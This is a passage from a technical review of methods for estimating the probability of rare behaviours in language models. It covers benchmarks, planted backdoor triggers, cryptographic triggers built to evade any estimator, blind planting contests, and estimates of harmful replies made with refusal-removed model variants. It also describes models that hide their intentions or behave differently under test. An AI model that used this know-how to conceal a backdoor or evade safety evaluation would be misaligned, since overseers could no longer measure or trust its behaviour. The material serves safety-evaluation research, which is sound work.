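$$\exp\left(-\left(\frac{a\mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}\right)^2 + b\right) + c,$$

with all four constants fitted to the reference probabilities of the targets.

Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), applies multilevel splitting to activations. It describes the whitened vectors with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and draws on this fitted distribution from then on. The score that measures progress is the target's margin over the best other token, which is negative until the target wins. Each stage works as follows:

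1. Score 2,000 vectors and set the threshold at the 60th percentile.
2. Discard the vectors below the threshold and copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each vector through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold. The gradient of the fitted distribution pulls the steps back towards typical activations.

The stages continue until the threshold reaches zero. If 40% of samples survive each stage, a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 stages. GA-AMLS can therefore estimate probabilities for events for which nobody has found an input, but these are probabilities under the fitted distribution, which treats the whitened coordinates as independent. Some of the vectors it produces may not correspond to any real input.

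### The 2024 ranking

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

These are Wu and Hilton's average Itakura-Saito losses over the eight distributions, after the fitted correction. Importance sampling has a lower loss than activation extrapolation at every model size, and GLD barely improves on a constant. ITGIS has the lowest loss on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton explain this by saying that larger models are less nearly linear and depend more on interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores. The results on the fill-in template fit this explanation well, since the loss for ITGIS rises from 0.80 at one layer to 2.30 at four, while the loss for MHIS falls from 1.23 to 0.55.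 But on random Spanish tokens, ITGIS still has the lower loss at four layers, 1.66 compared with 2.19 for MHIS.

Wu and Hilton say that the results were qualitatively the same on the development and test distributions. Their published losses, averaged separately for each set, mostly support this. ITGIS has the lower average loss on both sets for the one-layer model, and MHIS does for the four-layer model. For the two-layer model, MHIS has the lower loss on the development distributions (1.68 versus 1.98) but ITGIS has the lower loss on the test distributions (1.41 versus 1.63), so the tiny difference in the table for that model shouldn't be taken seriously.

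On the four-layer model, the best method, MHIS, is typically off by a factor of about 5, even after a correction fitted to known answers. The best constant is off by a factor of about 14. Both factors are root-mean-square errors in log space, converted to ratios. Wu himself calls the baselines in this experiment "quite weak".

### The 2026 ranking

Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates with their shifted loss. They also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results. The table shows average losses with symmetric penalties ($\alpha = 1.5$) and with heavier penalties for underestimation ($\alpha = 2$). Only scores with the same $\alpha$ are comparable.

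| Method | $\alpha = 1.5$: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | $\alpha = 2$: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

In the new table, importance sampling is far behind because ITGIS and MHIS often failed to find a triggering input for the rarest targets and returned zero. The fitted correction had hidden these failures by replacing each zero with a constant, which is a reasonable guess when all the targets lie between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The size of the gap depends on the penalty chosen for a zero.

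QLD avoids estimates of zero, but it overestimates, and more so for rarer targets. On the four-layer model, its symmetric loss is 95 for targets with 5 to 19 hits in the reference run and 10 for those with at least 2,000. If every estimate in a group were too high by the same factor, a loss of 95 would mean a factor of about 2,500, and a loss of 10 would mean a factor of about 46.

Of the two activation methods, GA-AMLS gives estimates that are centred closer to the truth than QLD's but are more scattered, so some are far too low. The better method therefore depends on the score. Across the 24 combinations of model and distribution, GA-AMLS has the lower loss in 20 at $\alpha = 1.5$, but QLD has the lower loss in all 24 at $\alpha = 2$ because its errors are mostly in the direction that this score penalises less.

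A few extreme cases also dominate some of these averages. For example, hexadecimal strings account for about 93% of GA-AMLS's total loss on the two-layer model at $\alpha = 2$.

The improvement from GA-AMLS requires a lot of computation. Parulekar and Liu report about $3 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per target, 800 to 1,000 times as many as QLD. Their figures for ITGIS imply that one forward pass of the two-layer model takes about $3.5 \times 10^8$ operations, so GA-AMLS uses the equivalent of more than 8 million passes per target. Naive sampling with that many passes would get about eight hits at $p = 10^{-6}$. Running GA-AMLS on all 256 targets takes about half as much computation as the $2^{32}$-sample reference run, which provides estimates for every token at once. The method therefore makes more sense for a few very rare targets than for many moderately rare ones.

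### Noise in the reference

The reference probabilities are estimates too. A token with $p = 10^{-9}$ has an expected count of $2^{32} \times 10^{-9} \approx 4.3$, so by the $1/\sqrt{np}$ formula its reference probability has a relative error of 48%. The error falls to 15% at $10^{-8}$ and 4.8% at $10^{-7}$.

This noise is small compared with the estimators' errors. In $\log_{10}$ units, its standard deviation is at most about 0.19, while Parulekar and Liu found that the errors of QLD and GA-AMLS had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.1 across tokens. A perfect estimator would have an average Itakura-Saito loss of about 0.1 on tokens at $p = 10^{-9}$ included in the benchmark, and the lowest average any method achieved is 1.37. The noise would matter much more for an estimator accurate to within 50%, which would be indistinguishable from a perfect one on the benchmark's rarest tokens.

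A subtler problem is that choosing targets by their observed counts biases the references upward near the lower limit of $10^{-9}$, which admits any token with at least five hits. A token whose true probability is $5 \times 10^{-10}$ has an expected count of 2.15, but under the Poisson distribution it has a 6.7% chance of reaching five. When it does, its reference is at least 2.3 times too high, and a perfect estimate looks like an underestimate. Tokens with true probabilities above $10^{-9}$ are excluded if they get fewer than five hits, so their low references don't offset this bias. More than half of the tokens at exactly $10^{-9}$ get fewer than five hits.

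The overall bias depends on how many rarer tokens there are to get lucky. Suppose the number of tokens with expected count near $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-1-s}$. Multiplying by the Poisson probability of $K$ hits, which is proportional to $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^K$, gives

$$e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{K-1-s},$$

a gamma distribution with mean $K - s$. If every factor of ten in probability contains the same number of tokens, $s = 0$ and the references are right on average for each observed count. If each step down by a factor of ten contains ten times as many tokens, $s = 1$. Tokens with five hits then have an average expected count of four, so their references are about 25% too high, compared with 2% for tokens with 50 hits.

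Parulekar and Liu checked how much the noisy targets affected their results by dropping all those with fewer than 20 hits, and then all those with fewer than 50. The first filter removes a little over a fifth of the targets and the second about a third. This weakened the case for GA-AMLS under the symmetric score, especially on the two-layer model. Pooling the targets from all eight distributions on that model gives the following averages:

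| Targets included | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53 | 40 |
| At least 20 hits | 38 | 45 |
| At least 50 hits | 31 | 51 |

On the other two models GA-AMLS stays ahead after filtering. It also stays ahead when the score gives extra weight to rarer targets.

Filtering removes rare targets along with noisy ones, and GA-AMLS does better on rare targets, so the change on the two-layer model doesn't show that noise caused the original result. GA-AMLS has the lower loss on all three models among targets with 50 to 199 hits, whose references are accurate to about 14%, but QLD has the lower loss on the two-layer and four-layer models among targets with at least 2,000 hits. Which method has the lower overall loss therefore depends on the mix of rare and common targets in the test.

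### How far the results carry

Sampling tokens independently makes the benchmark convenient, but the tokens in real prompts depend on one another. ITGIS requires independence by definition, and MHIS relies on it to generate proposals with little compute. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the inputs with a second language model, which would require changes to some of the methods.

The events are also much simpler than the behaviours people worry about. Wu and Hilton point out that if a single output token were dangerous, a developer could filter it out. Harmful behaviour is more likely to involve a long reply or a series of actions. This limitation affects the activation methods most, because QLD and GA-AMLS both require that a single activation vector determine whether the event has occurred. When a grader judges a complete reply, as in the work of Liu and colleagues, no single vector determines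 the grader's verdict. The benchmark also leaves out the randomness of sampled replies.

The benchmark models are also much smaller than modern ones. The best importance sampling method changed between the one-layer and four-layer models, so there is little reason to expect the ranking to hold in a model with a hundred layers. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether the error patterns of GA-AMLS persist at modern scale. The benchmark can still rule methods out with little compute. A method whose estimates collapse to zero or are a thousand times too high on a four-layer model needs a good explanation for that failure before anyone trusts it on a larger one.

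### Sizing a reference run

If the rarest target has probability $p_{\min}$ and its reference should have a relative error of $r$, the error formula for naive sampling gives the number of runs:

$$N = \frac{1}{r^2\, p_{\min}}.$$

| Expected hits | Relative error | Noise in $\log_{10}$ units | Smallest $p$ with $2^{32}$ runs | Runs needed at $p = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.19 | $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 5 billion |
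| 20 | 22% | 0.10 | $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | 20 billion |
| 50 | 14% | 0.06 | $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 50 billion |
| 100 | 10% | 0.04 | $2.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 100 billion |

A team planning its own benchmark could proceed as follows:

1. **Decide how accurate the estimators might be.** The variances of the estimator's error and the reference noise add. If the estimator scatters by a factor of three (0.5 in $\log_{10}$ units), a reference with 20 hits inflates the apparent scatter by only about 2%. To confirm that an estimator is accurate to 10%, the reference should be accurate to about 3%, which takes around 1,000 hits.
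2. **Set $p_{\min}$ from the affordable number of runs.** If the resulting limit is too high to be interesting, a smaller model is usually a better remedy than accepting references with five hits.
3. **Choose the targets with one run and score them with another.** The second run's counts are then free of selection bias. A team that can afford only one large run can split it in half. It should keep every chosen target, including any that get few or no hits the second time, and score those with the binomial likelihood.
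4. **Count as many events as possible in each run.** Adding another target costs almost nothing if the program can check for it while the model is running.
5. **Set the estimators' budget low enough that naive sampling fails.** For a chance of at most 5% of seeing any hit, the budget multiplied by the largest target probability should be no more than 0.05. With 65,536 calls, this means keeping targets below about $8 \times 10^{-7}$. The budget should limit arithmetic operations or running time, not just model calls.

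Suppose a small model handles 10,000 inputs a second and the team wants references accurate to 20%, which requires 25 expected hits. Reaching $p = 10^{-8}$ then takes 2.5 billion runs, or about three days. Reaching $10^{-9}$ takes 29 days. The separate run for choosing targets takes additional time.

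## Behaviours planted with a known probability

Estimating the probability of a rare behaviour by counting takes billions of runs. A tester can avoid many of these runs by planting the behaviour in the model and calculating its probability. The tester picks a trigger, calculates how often it appears in the input distribution, and makes the model misbehave whenever it does. Suppose the trigger is one particular token in the third position and another in the seventh, each with a probability of $10^{-4}$ in its position. If tokens are independent, as in the inputs Wu and Hilton use, the trigger appears with probability $10^{-8}$.

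The trigger's probability depends heavily on how the tester defines it. Take a 30-token input in which each of the two trigger tokens has probability $10^{-4}$ at every position. If the second must directly follow the first, there are 29 possible placements and the probability is about $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. If the two can appear anywhere, in either order, there are 870 placements and the probability is about $8.7 \times 10^{-6}$.

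In real text, multiplying the frequencies of a trigger's parts can give a badly wrong estimate of how often they appear together. A first name and a surname might each appear in one message in 10,000 and appear together in one message in 20,000, which is 5,000 times as often as independence predicts. The tester can instead count how often the full trigger appears in a large archive, since a text search takes far less compute than running a model on the same messages. The tester can also insert the trigger into inputs at random at a chosen rate, which fixes the rate exactly but slightly changes the input distribution.

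### What training leaves uncertain

Write $T$ for the trigger appearing and $B$ for the model misbehaving. Then

$$p = \Pr(T)\Pr(B \mid T) + \Pr(\text{no } T)\Pr(B \mid \text{no } T).$$

The first term, $\Pr(B \mid T)$, is easy to estimate. If the tester writes the trigger into 1,000 inputs and the model misbehaves on all of them, $\Pr(B \mid T)$ is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence.

The second term is the leak, meaning misbehaviour without the trigger. If the tester runs ten million inputs that don't contain the trigger and the model behaves well every time, the $3/n$ rule shows only that the leak is below $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which is thirty times the planted probability. The true $p$ could be anywhere from $10^{-8}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{-7}$. An estimate of $10^{-7}$ might be ten times too high or exactly right, but an estimate of $10^{-10}$ is at least about 100 times too low. Training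 in a trigger therefore sets a lower limit on $p$, which can expose underestimates and zero collapse but is little help in detecting moderate overestimates.

Showing that the leak is small takes a number of runs comparable to counting the behaviour directly. To show that the leak is at most a fraction $r$ of the planted probability $\tau$, the tester needs $3/(r\tau)$ runs with no leak, while a direct count with relative error $r$ needs $1/(r^2\tau)$ runs. For $r = 10\%$ and $\tau = 10^{-8}$, that is 3 billion runs compared with 10 billion.

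Some of the leak can be checked with far fewer runs. A model trained to misbehave when two tokens appear together might sometimes misbehave when only one appears. If it does so on one in 10,000 of the inputs that contain exactly one of the tokens, this adds $2 \times 10^{-8}$ to $p$, twice the planted amount, and ten million random runs would probably not reveal it. The tester can instead put exactly one of the two tokens in every test input. The table shows how many clean runs are needed to limit each part of the leak to $10^{-9}$, a tenth of the planted probability.

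| Inputs containing | Share of the distribution | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of the tokens | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 600,000 |
| Neither token | 0.9998 | 3 billion |

The second row is the obstacle, because no amount of clever test design tells the tester which ordinary inputs to try.

### Fixing the value by construction

A tester can avoid those 3 billion runs only if the model's good behaviour follows from how somebody built it. For the single-token events in the previous section, a small gate is enough. Let $u$ be 1 if the first token is in its place and 0 otherwise, and define $v$ the same way for the second. Replace the target's score $\ell_t(x)$ with

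$$\ell_t(x) - H + 2H\max(0,\, u + v - 1).$$

The target's score rises by $H$ when both tokens are present and falls by $H$ otherwise. If $H$ is larger than any possible gap between the model's scores, the target scores highest exactly when the trigger appears, and $p$ is exactly $10^{-8}$.

For longer behaviours, the tester can combine a clean model, a misbehaving model and a switch that sends inputs containing the trigger to the misbehaving one. But the clean model might still misbehave, so the tester knows $p$ only if the clean model has few enough possible outputs to check, for example because it picks its replies from an approved list. Compilers that turn short programs into transformer weights offer similar certainty inside a standard architecture, although the networks they produce are much tidier than trained ones.

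A gate like this is hard for most of the estimators described so far. Gradient-guided importance sampling gets no information about the gate from inputs that contain neither token, because the last term is flat there, and only about 13 of 65,536 random inputs contain exactly one. Activation extrapolation gets even less information, because the gate contributes nothing to almost every recorded input, so the fitted distribution has no spread in the relevant direction.

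An estimator that could find the gate in the weights would do much better. Each token appears about 6.6 times in 65,536 inputs, so counting the two tokens separately and multiplying their frequencies gives roughly $10^{-8}$, with a relative error of about 55%. The Alignment Research Center hopes to use this strategy on real models. In its example, a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once. If each direction depends on a feature that is active in 1% of inputs, and the features are independent, the strategy gives an estimate of $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$ without finding a catastrophic input.

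### Random networks

Networks with random weights are a different kind of test case, because nobody plants a behaviour in them. Researchers know how the weights are generated and can prove how accurate an estimator should be on average. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate matrix multiplication with a nonlinear function. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the small-transformer benchmark.) The paper estimates the average output of one particular network over Gaussian inputs.

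Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with the known distribution of the inputs and carries a summary of the activations from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian shape. An exact rule gives the effect of each matrix multiplication on the cumulants. For the nonlinear steps, the method approximates the function with a series of polynomials and uses this to compute the new cumulants from the old ones.

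For a fixed number of layers, tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the measured errors shrank at the same rate on networks with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Storing the cumulants more compactly lets the method reach a given accuracy with about $n$ times less computation than naive sampling, if the network is wide enough.

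To create rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3. They used 205 random networks, each with four hidden layers and 256 units wide, and tracked cumulants up to third order. In their main experiments, they used an average over $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) samples as the reference. The method used about as many arithmetic operations as 5,695 naive samples, so it is fair to compare it with naive sampling of that size, which rarely detects events much less likely than $1/5{,}695$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$.

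At probabilities around $2 \times 10^{-6}$, 100 times below the sampling limit, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%. Naive sampling's error there would be about 1,000% by the usual formula. Cumulant propagation remained more accurate than all the alternatives down to probabilities of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, nearly 10,000 times below the limit. For the smallest probabilities, no method was clearly more accurate than an estimate of zero.

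Fitting a Gaussian to sampled scores gave about the same errors as computing the mean and variance from the weights, so most of the Gaussian method's error came from assuming a Gaussian shape. Adding a third cumulant estimated from samples reduced the error, and computing that cumulant from the weights reduced it further.

Wu and colleagues score the estimates by grouping the networks into probability bands about a factor of ten wide and dividing the root-mean-square error by the root-mean-square probability. Estimates of zero always score 100%, while estimates ten times too high score 900%. The measure therefore penalises zero collapse lightly, and a score based on ratios could change the ranking at the lowest probabilities.

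It's unclear how much of this success would carry over to trained models. The method's accuracy falls as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, tracking fourth-order cumulants was less efficient than naive sampling. Training is a bigger problem, because it selects weights that work together in ways random weights don't. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as open problems, and think solving them will probably require access to the training history or the adversary's selection process. The Alignment Research Center, where they work, had earlier warned that treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate of how often it behaves catastrophically.

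### Triggers that search can't find

The cryptographic hash that defeats search is also a convenient trigger for a planted behaviour, because its output looks like random bits. Suppose the model misbehaves when the hash of its input begins with 27 zeros. Each bit is zero for about half of all inputs, so $p$ is about $2^{-27}$, or $7.5 \times 10^{-9}$. A tester can check this without running the model by hashing 13 billion inputs, which should produce about 100 hits.

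Changing any part of the input scrambles the whole hash, so a near miss doesn't help find a trigger. Gradients don't help either, so search is limited to guessing. The chance of finding at least one trigger in 65,536 guesses is about 0.05%.

An estimator that treats every bit it can't predict as a coin flip gets this case right, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy, because the same assumption can produce huge errors. Alignment Research Center describes a network that computes a pseudorandom bit in one layer, computes the same bit again in the next, and outputs 1 if the two agree, which they always do. An estimator that models each layer separately doesn't track how the first bit was computed, so it treats the two as independent and returns 0.5. With 27 bits instead of one, it would return $7.5 \times 10^{-9}$ for an event that is certain to happen. A test set should include both networks,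 since an estimator has to detect when two apparently random quantities are the same quantity.

A date trigger is difficult for another reason. In Hilton's 2032 example, the trigger is the model's own conclusion about the date, and nobody can calculate how often a distribution of documents would lead it to that conclusion. A tester could instead use the written string "2032", which has a known frequency, but that trigger is less realistic and is one of the first things any search would try.

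Extrapolation may not work on it either. If none of the recorded inputs comes close to triggering the misbehaviour, the model's activations may contain no trace of it. Hilton hopes that the misbehaviour depends on several simpler checks. One neuron might respond to the president's name and two others to other details, and an algorithm might find from the weights that the model misbehaves when all three fire. If each neuron fires on one input in 1,000, each would fire about 66 times in 65,536 runs, and multiplying the three rates gives a probability of $10^{-9}$. But this assumes that the checks are independent, which they won't be when 2032 arrives, because every real newspaper will then satisfy all three.

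### When the planter wants to win

The examples so far assume that whoever plants the behaviour is trying to help. A hostile planter, or a model that deliberately hides its intentions, would choose the trigger that the estimator handles worst, and reliable estimation may then be impossible.

Alignment Research Center accepts much of this. It notes that accurately estimating the average of an arbitrary efficiently computable function is at least NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Its example is a model that behaves catastrophically when its input satisfies a particular logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_3$ is false or $x_4$ is true". A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables 7/8 of the time. Treating $C$ clauses as independent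 gives

$$\hat{p} = \left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{C},$$

which is about $10^{-8}$ for 138 clauses. If somebody chose the formula at random, this is exactly the right average over the formulas they might have chosen.

A planter can easily make an estimate wrong if it treats all clauses as independent. Suppose there are 100 variables and the planter writes all 138 clauses without using "is false". An assignment in which most variables are true then satisfies many clauses together. The Alignment Research Center's next method accounts for this by treating clauses as independent only among assignments with the same number of true variables. For this formula it gives roughly $3 \times 10^{-5}$, a few thousand times higher than the estimate that assumes full independence. The planter can then use a subtler pattern, and there is no guarantee that the estimator will find every pattern before the planter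 does.

Cryptography lets a planter hide a behaviour from any estimator that is feasible to run. Let $G$ be a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a 128-bit secret into a 256-bit string that nobody can feasibly distinguish from a random one. The planter stores a 256-bit string $h$ in the model, which misbehaves on an input $x$ when $G(x) = h$. In one version, the planter picks a secret $s$ and stores $h = G(s)$, so $s$ triggers the behaviour. In the other, $h$ is random, and there is almost certainly no trigger because $G$ can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings. If a feasible estimator gave noticeably different answers for the two versions, it could be used to distinguish $G$'s output from random strings, which is assumed to be infeasible. This holds even for an estimator that can read every weight.

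On random 128-bit inputs, the two versions fail with probabilities of about $2^{-128}$ and zero, so confusing them does no harm to a forecast of ordinary traffic. The Alignment Research Center discusses an abstract case, a function that is equally likely to have one triggering input out of $N$ or none, and suggests that $1/(2N)$ is a reasonable estimate. This is the correct average over the two possibilities. But a buyer can't use it to determine whether a particular model has a trigger, and anyone who knows $s$ can make the version with the trigger fail every time.

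Hilton similarly concedes that there may be no efficient way to tell whether a model contains a backdoor, and that an estimator may need advice pointing it out. In the example above, the advice would be $s$. The formal conjecture behind his group's work allows for this kind of help. As Wu and colleagues state it, reasoning about a network's mechanisms can match any estimation procedure if it can draw on the training history or selection process that produced the parameters. An honest developer could supply that information, though someone who planted a backdoor maliciously wouldn't.

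The trigger could be something the planter doesn't know. A model might show the planted behaviour only when its input contains the prime factors of a huge published number that nobody has yet factored. Any input distribution that testers can write down will give the right factors a negligible probability, so a perfect estimator would correctly report almost no risk until somebody factored the number. The Alignment Research Center itself raises this kind of puzzle and says that wider test distributions won't catch every case. Hilton suggests defining a distribution by a property of its inputs, such as a hash that starts with a long run of zeros, without having to produce any of them, which could help with puzzles the testers think of.

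For the rest, Alignment Research Center hopes to make estimates that use all the information in the model or its training process. A model that is deliberately waiting for an opportunity to misbehave must contain information that identifies the opportunity, and the estimator should be able to use that information too. This is a lower standard than accuracy on every possible function, and probably the right one for detecting deliberate misbehaviour. But nobody has a procedure for measuring what information a model contains, so it's hard to tell when an estimator has met the standard. The standard also helps less with accidental failures, because a model may contain no information about how often ordinary users will write the odd combination of words that triggers one.

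### Blind planting and seeded faults

Someone who knows the planted probability can tune an estimator until its output matches, often without meaning to. A blind design guards against this by having one team plant the behaviours and another estimate their probabilities without knowing the true values.

The planting team might prepare 40 models. Twenty contain triggers for the behaviour under test, with probabilities from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$. The other 20 go through the same training with triggers that change something harmless, so that signs of extra training don't reveal which models contain the behaviour. The team writes down the triggers and probabilities and publishes a hash of the file, so that anyone can check later that nobody edited it. The estimating team receives the models, the input distribution, the grader and a fixed compute budget, and returns an estimate for each model.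 Both teams agree on how to score the estimates before they start.

They should also agree on what else the estimating team sees. Withholding the training history tests whether an outside auditor could find the behaviour, while providing it tests what a developer could learn about its own model. If there are several rounds, the planting team should vary the type of trigger. Otherwise, estimators may learn that the trigger is always a pair of odd tokens.

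A contest with only 20 planted behaviours gives a rough estimate of the estimating team's detection rate. If the team detects 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. False alarms are also hard to judge, because the supposedly harmless models might misbehave at some tiny rate that nobody has measured.

Software engineers use a related technique called mutation testing, in which they put known bugs into a program and count how many its tests catch. Safety testers can do the same with an evaluation by planting a fault at several rates and plotting the fraction of faults detected at each. This measures the evaluation's sensitivity. A pass rate doesn't, because a model that passes 97% of its tests might be nearly harmless, or the tests might miss most of what is wrong with it.

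For naive sampling, the chance of detecting a planted fault can be calculated from the fault's probability. With 65,536 runs, the chance of seeing the fault at least once reaches 50% when its probability is about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ and 95% at about $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$. A better method should reach the same detection rates at lower probabilities with the same computation. A high detection rate doesn't show that a method is accurate, because an estimator that always returns $10^{-6}$ would detect every planted fault and also flag every harmless model.

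The comparison with software is limited because a capable model, unlike an ordinary program, might change its behaviour because it is being tested. Its failure rate on the test inputs would then be a poor guide to its failure rate in use.

### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

Planted behaviours might be easier to find than those that arise in training. Researchers usually train one short trigger to produce one distinct behaviour, which may change the weights in a strong and concentrated way. A natural failure might have thousands of weak causes. For example, a long reply can reach the same harmful ending in an enormous number of ways, and an estimator that is good at finding a single trigger might miss nearly all of them. Success on planted behaviours would then make the estimator look much better than it is.

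Planted behaviours might also be harder to estimate than natural ones. The gate described earlier does nothing on ordinary inputs, so activation extrapolation has no tail to work from. Extrapolation relies on near misses, in which the target's score rises some of the way, and many natural behaviours produce them. QLD did much better than a constant guess on the natural tokens of the small-transformer benchmark, but it would probably return zero for the gate. We could infer little from that failure about its accuracy on natural behaviours, though it would matter a great deal if the concern is a model that deliberately waits for a signal.

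An experiment on the benchmark's four-layer model could show the direction of the difference between planted and natural behaviours. A team could plant 50 triggers for different target tokens in a copy of the model, with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-5}$, and pick 50 natural tokens in the same range. One reference run of $2^{32}$ inputs would measure the probabilities in both groups, including any leaks, to within about 15% or better. If an estimator's errors scatter by a factor of three in each group (0.5 in $\log_{10}$ units), the difference between the two average log errors has a standard error of 0.1. The experiment could therefore detect an extra bias of about a factor of 1.6 on planted behaviours. It should include several planting methods, since a hand-built gate and a trigger learned from a thousand examples may differ from each other as much as either differs from a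 natural behaviour.

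## Reference runs on full-size chat models and agents

Counting whole replies or completed tasks takes far more computation than counting single tokens. Measuring a probability of $10^{-6}$ to within 20% takes 25 million replies. At 200 tokens each, that is 5 billion tokens for one prompt, and about 1.6 trillion for the 313 harmful requests that Angell and colleagues use. Dorman and colleagues put the traffic of Google's Gemini models at around $10^{15}$ tokens a month, so a large developer could run all 313 requests with a little over an hour of that capacity. Academic groups have stopped at 10,000 or 100,000 replies per prompt.

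### Harmful replies to a fixed request

Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of each request separately, on five openly available chat models. A small language model fine-tuned as a grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and replies that score 0.75 or more count as harmful.

Their importance sampling proposals are less safe versions of the model under test, made by shifting its activations by an adjustable amount so that it refuses less often. A strong shift makes harmful replies common, but many are ones the original model would hardly ever write, so the importance weights become very uneven. To keep the proposal close to the original, they blend the two models' next-token probabilities and switch to the original model after the opening tokens. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests, then use one proposal for all the requests.

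Each estimate uses 1,000 replies from the proposal, and each reference uses 10,000 from the original model. Most estimates fall close to their references, and Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also tested two of the models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, with 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

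The references are imprecise at the bottom of their range. The smallest nonzero value is $10^{-4}$, or one harmful reply in 10,000, and its exact 95% interval runs from $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{-4}$. A single comparison at $10^{-4}$ therefore can't distinguish a perfect estimate from one that is five times too high. With ten harmful replies, the interval runs from $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$.

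Angell and colleagues also leave out every request whose reference is zero. For Olmo-3-7B, the model with the fewest harmful replies, only 17.9% of requests produced any, so about 56 of the 313 remain. Leaving out the rest can hide overestimates. If an estimator returned 0.01 for a request with no harmful replies in 10,000, the comparison would exclude this large error, since a rate of 0.01 implies about 100 harmful replies. The binomial likelihood could be used to score estimates for those requests.

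The treatment of zero estimates also affects how large the saving looks. Before taking log ratios, Angell and colleagues raise every estimate below $10^{-6}$ to that value. At $p = 10^{-4}$, 1,000 naive samples contain no harmful reply 90% of the time, and each resulting zero estimate counts as a hundredfold error. With a floor of $10^{-5}$, each would count as a tenfold error, and naive sampling would look much better on the same data.

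Some of the published estimates are far too small to check against the references, such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4 on one request. An estimate that small means that the original model would almost never write the harmful replies the proposal found. The proposal may have missed more likely ones.

High estimates are easier to check. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to bypass the safety training, and picked the rewording with the highest estimated risk. They then sampled 100 replies directly for each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the chosen rewordings. So the estimates can be used to find riskier wordings, at least where the risk is around 1% or more.

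### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

A method called logit path extrapolation also uses a less safe variant, but it avoids reweighting. Its developers tested it in 2026 on Qwen 3 4B, an open chat model, and a version modified to stop it refusing. At every token they mix the two models' scores,

$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{variant}},$$

and sample the next token from the mixture. They found that once the mixture complies with fewer than half of its attempts at a request, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises. They therefore measure the rate where compliance is common enough to count, fit a line, and extend it to the original model at $\alpha = 1$. If 30% of replies comply at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.75$, the line gives 0.033% for the original.

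The test used requests that the model never complied with in 100 replies, drawn from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. The developers split these by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 replies, then measured how well each method could tell the two groups apart. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a random request from the group with compliance gets a higher estimate than a random request from the other group. Logit path extrapolation matched naive sampling on this measure with up to 30 times fewer replies.

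The thirtyfold saving applies to ranking requests, not to estimating their probabilities. The groups are also noisy, because a request with $p = 10^{-5}$ has a 37% chance of producing no compliance in 100,000 replies. Logit path extrapolation beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling baseline sampled directly from the modified variant, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

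The fitting procedure probably pushes some estimates up. It works from the variant towards the original and stops at the first mixture with no compliant replies. With 100 replies per mixture, a mixture whose true rate is 0.3% has a 26% chance of producing at least one compliant reply, and its measured rate is then at least 1%. Including these overestimates flattens the line. Fitting the counts directly, including zeros, would avoid the problem.

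More basically, the variant might fail in different ways from the original. One commenter on the method imagines testing how often a model insults its users. The original says "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and "numbskull" once in a million, while the variant says "numbskull" constantly and never says "buffoon". Mixing in the variant makes only "numbskull" more common, so the line gives an estimate of one in a million, about 11 times too low. A variant could be adversarially trained to cause this error by raising one token's score so high that it hides every other way of failing.

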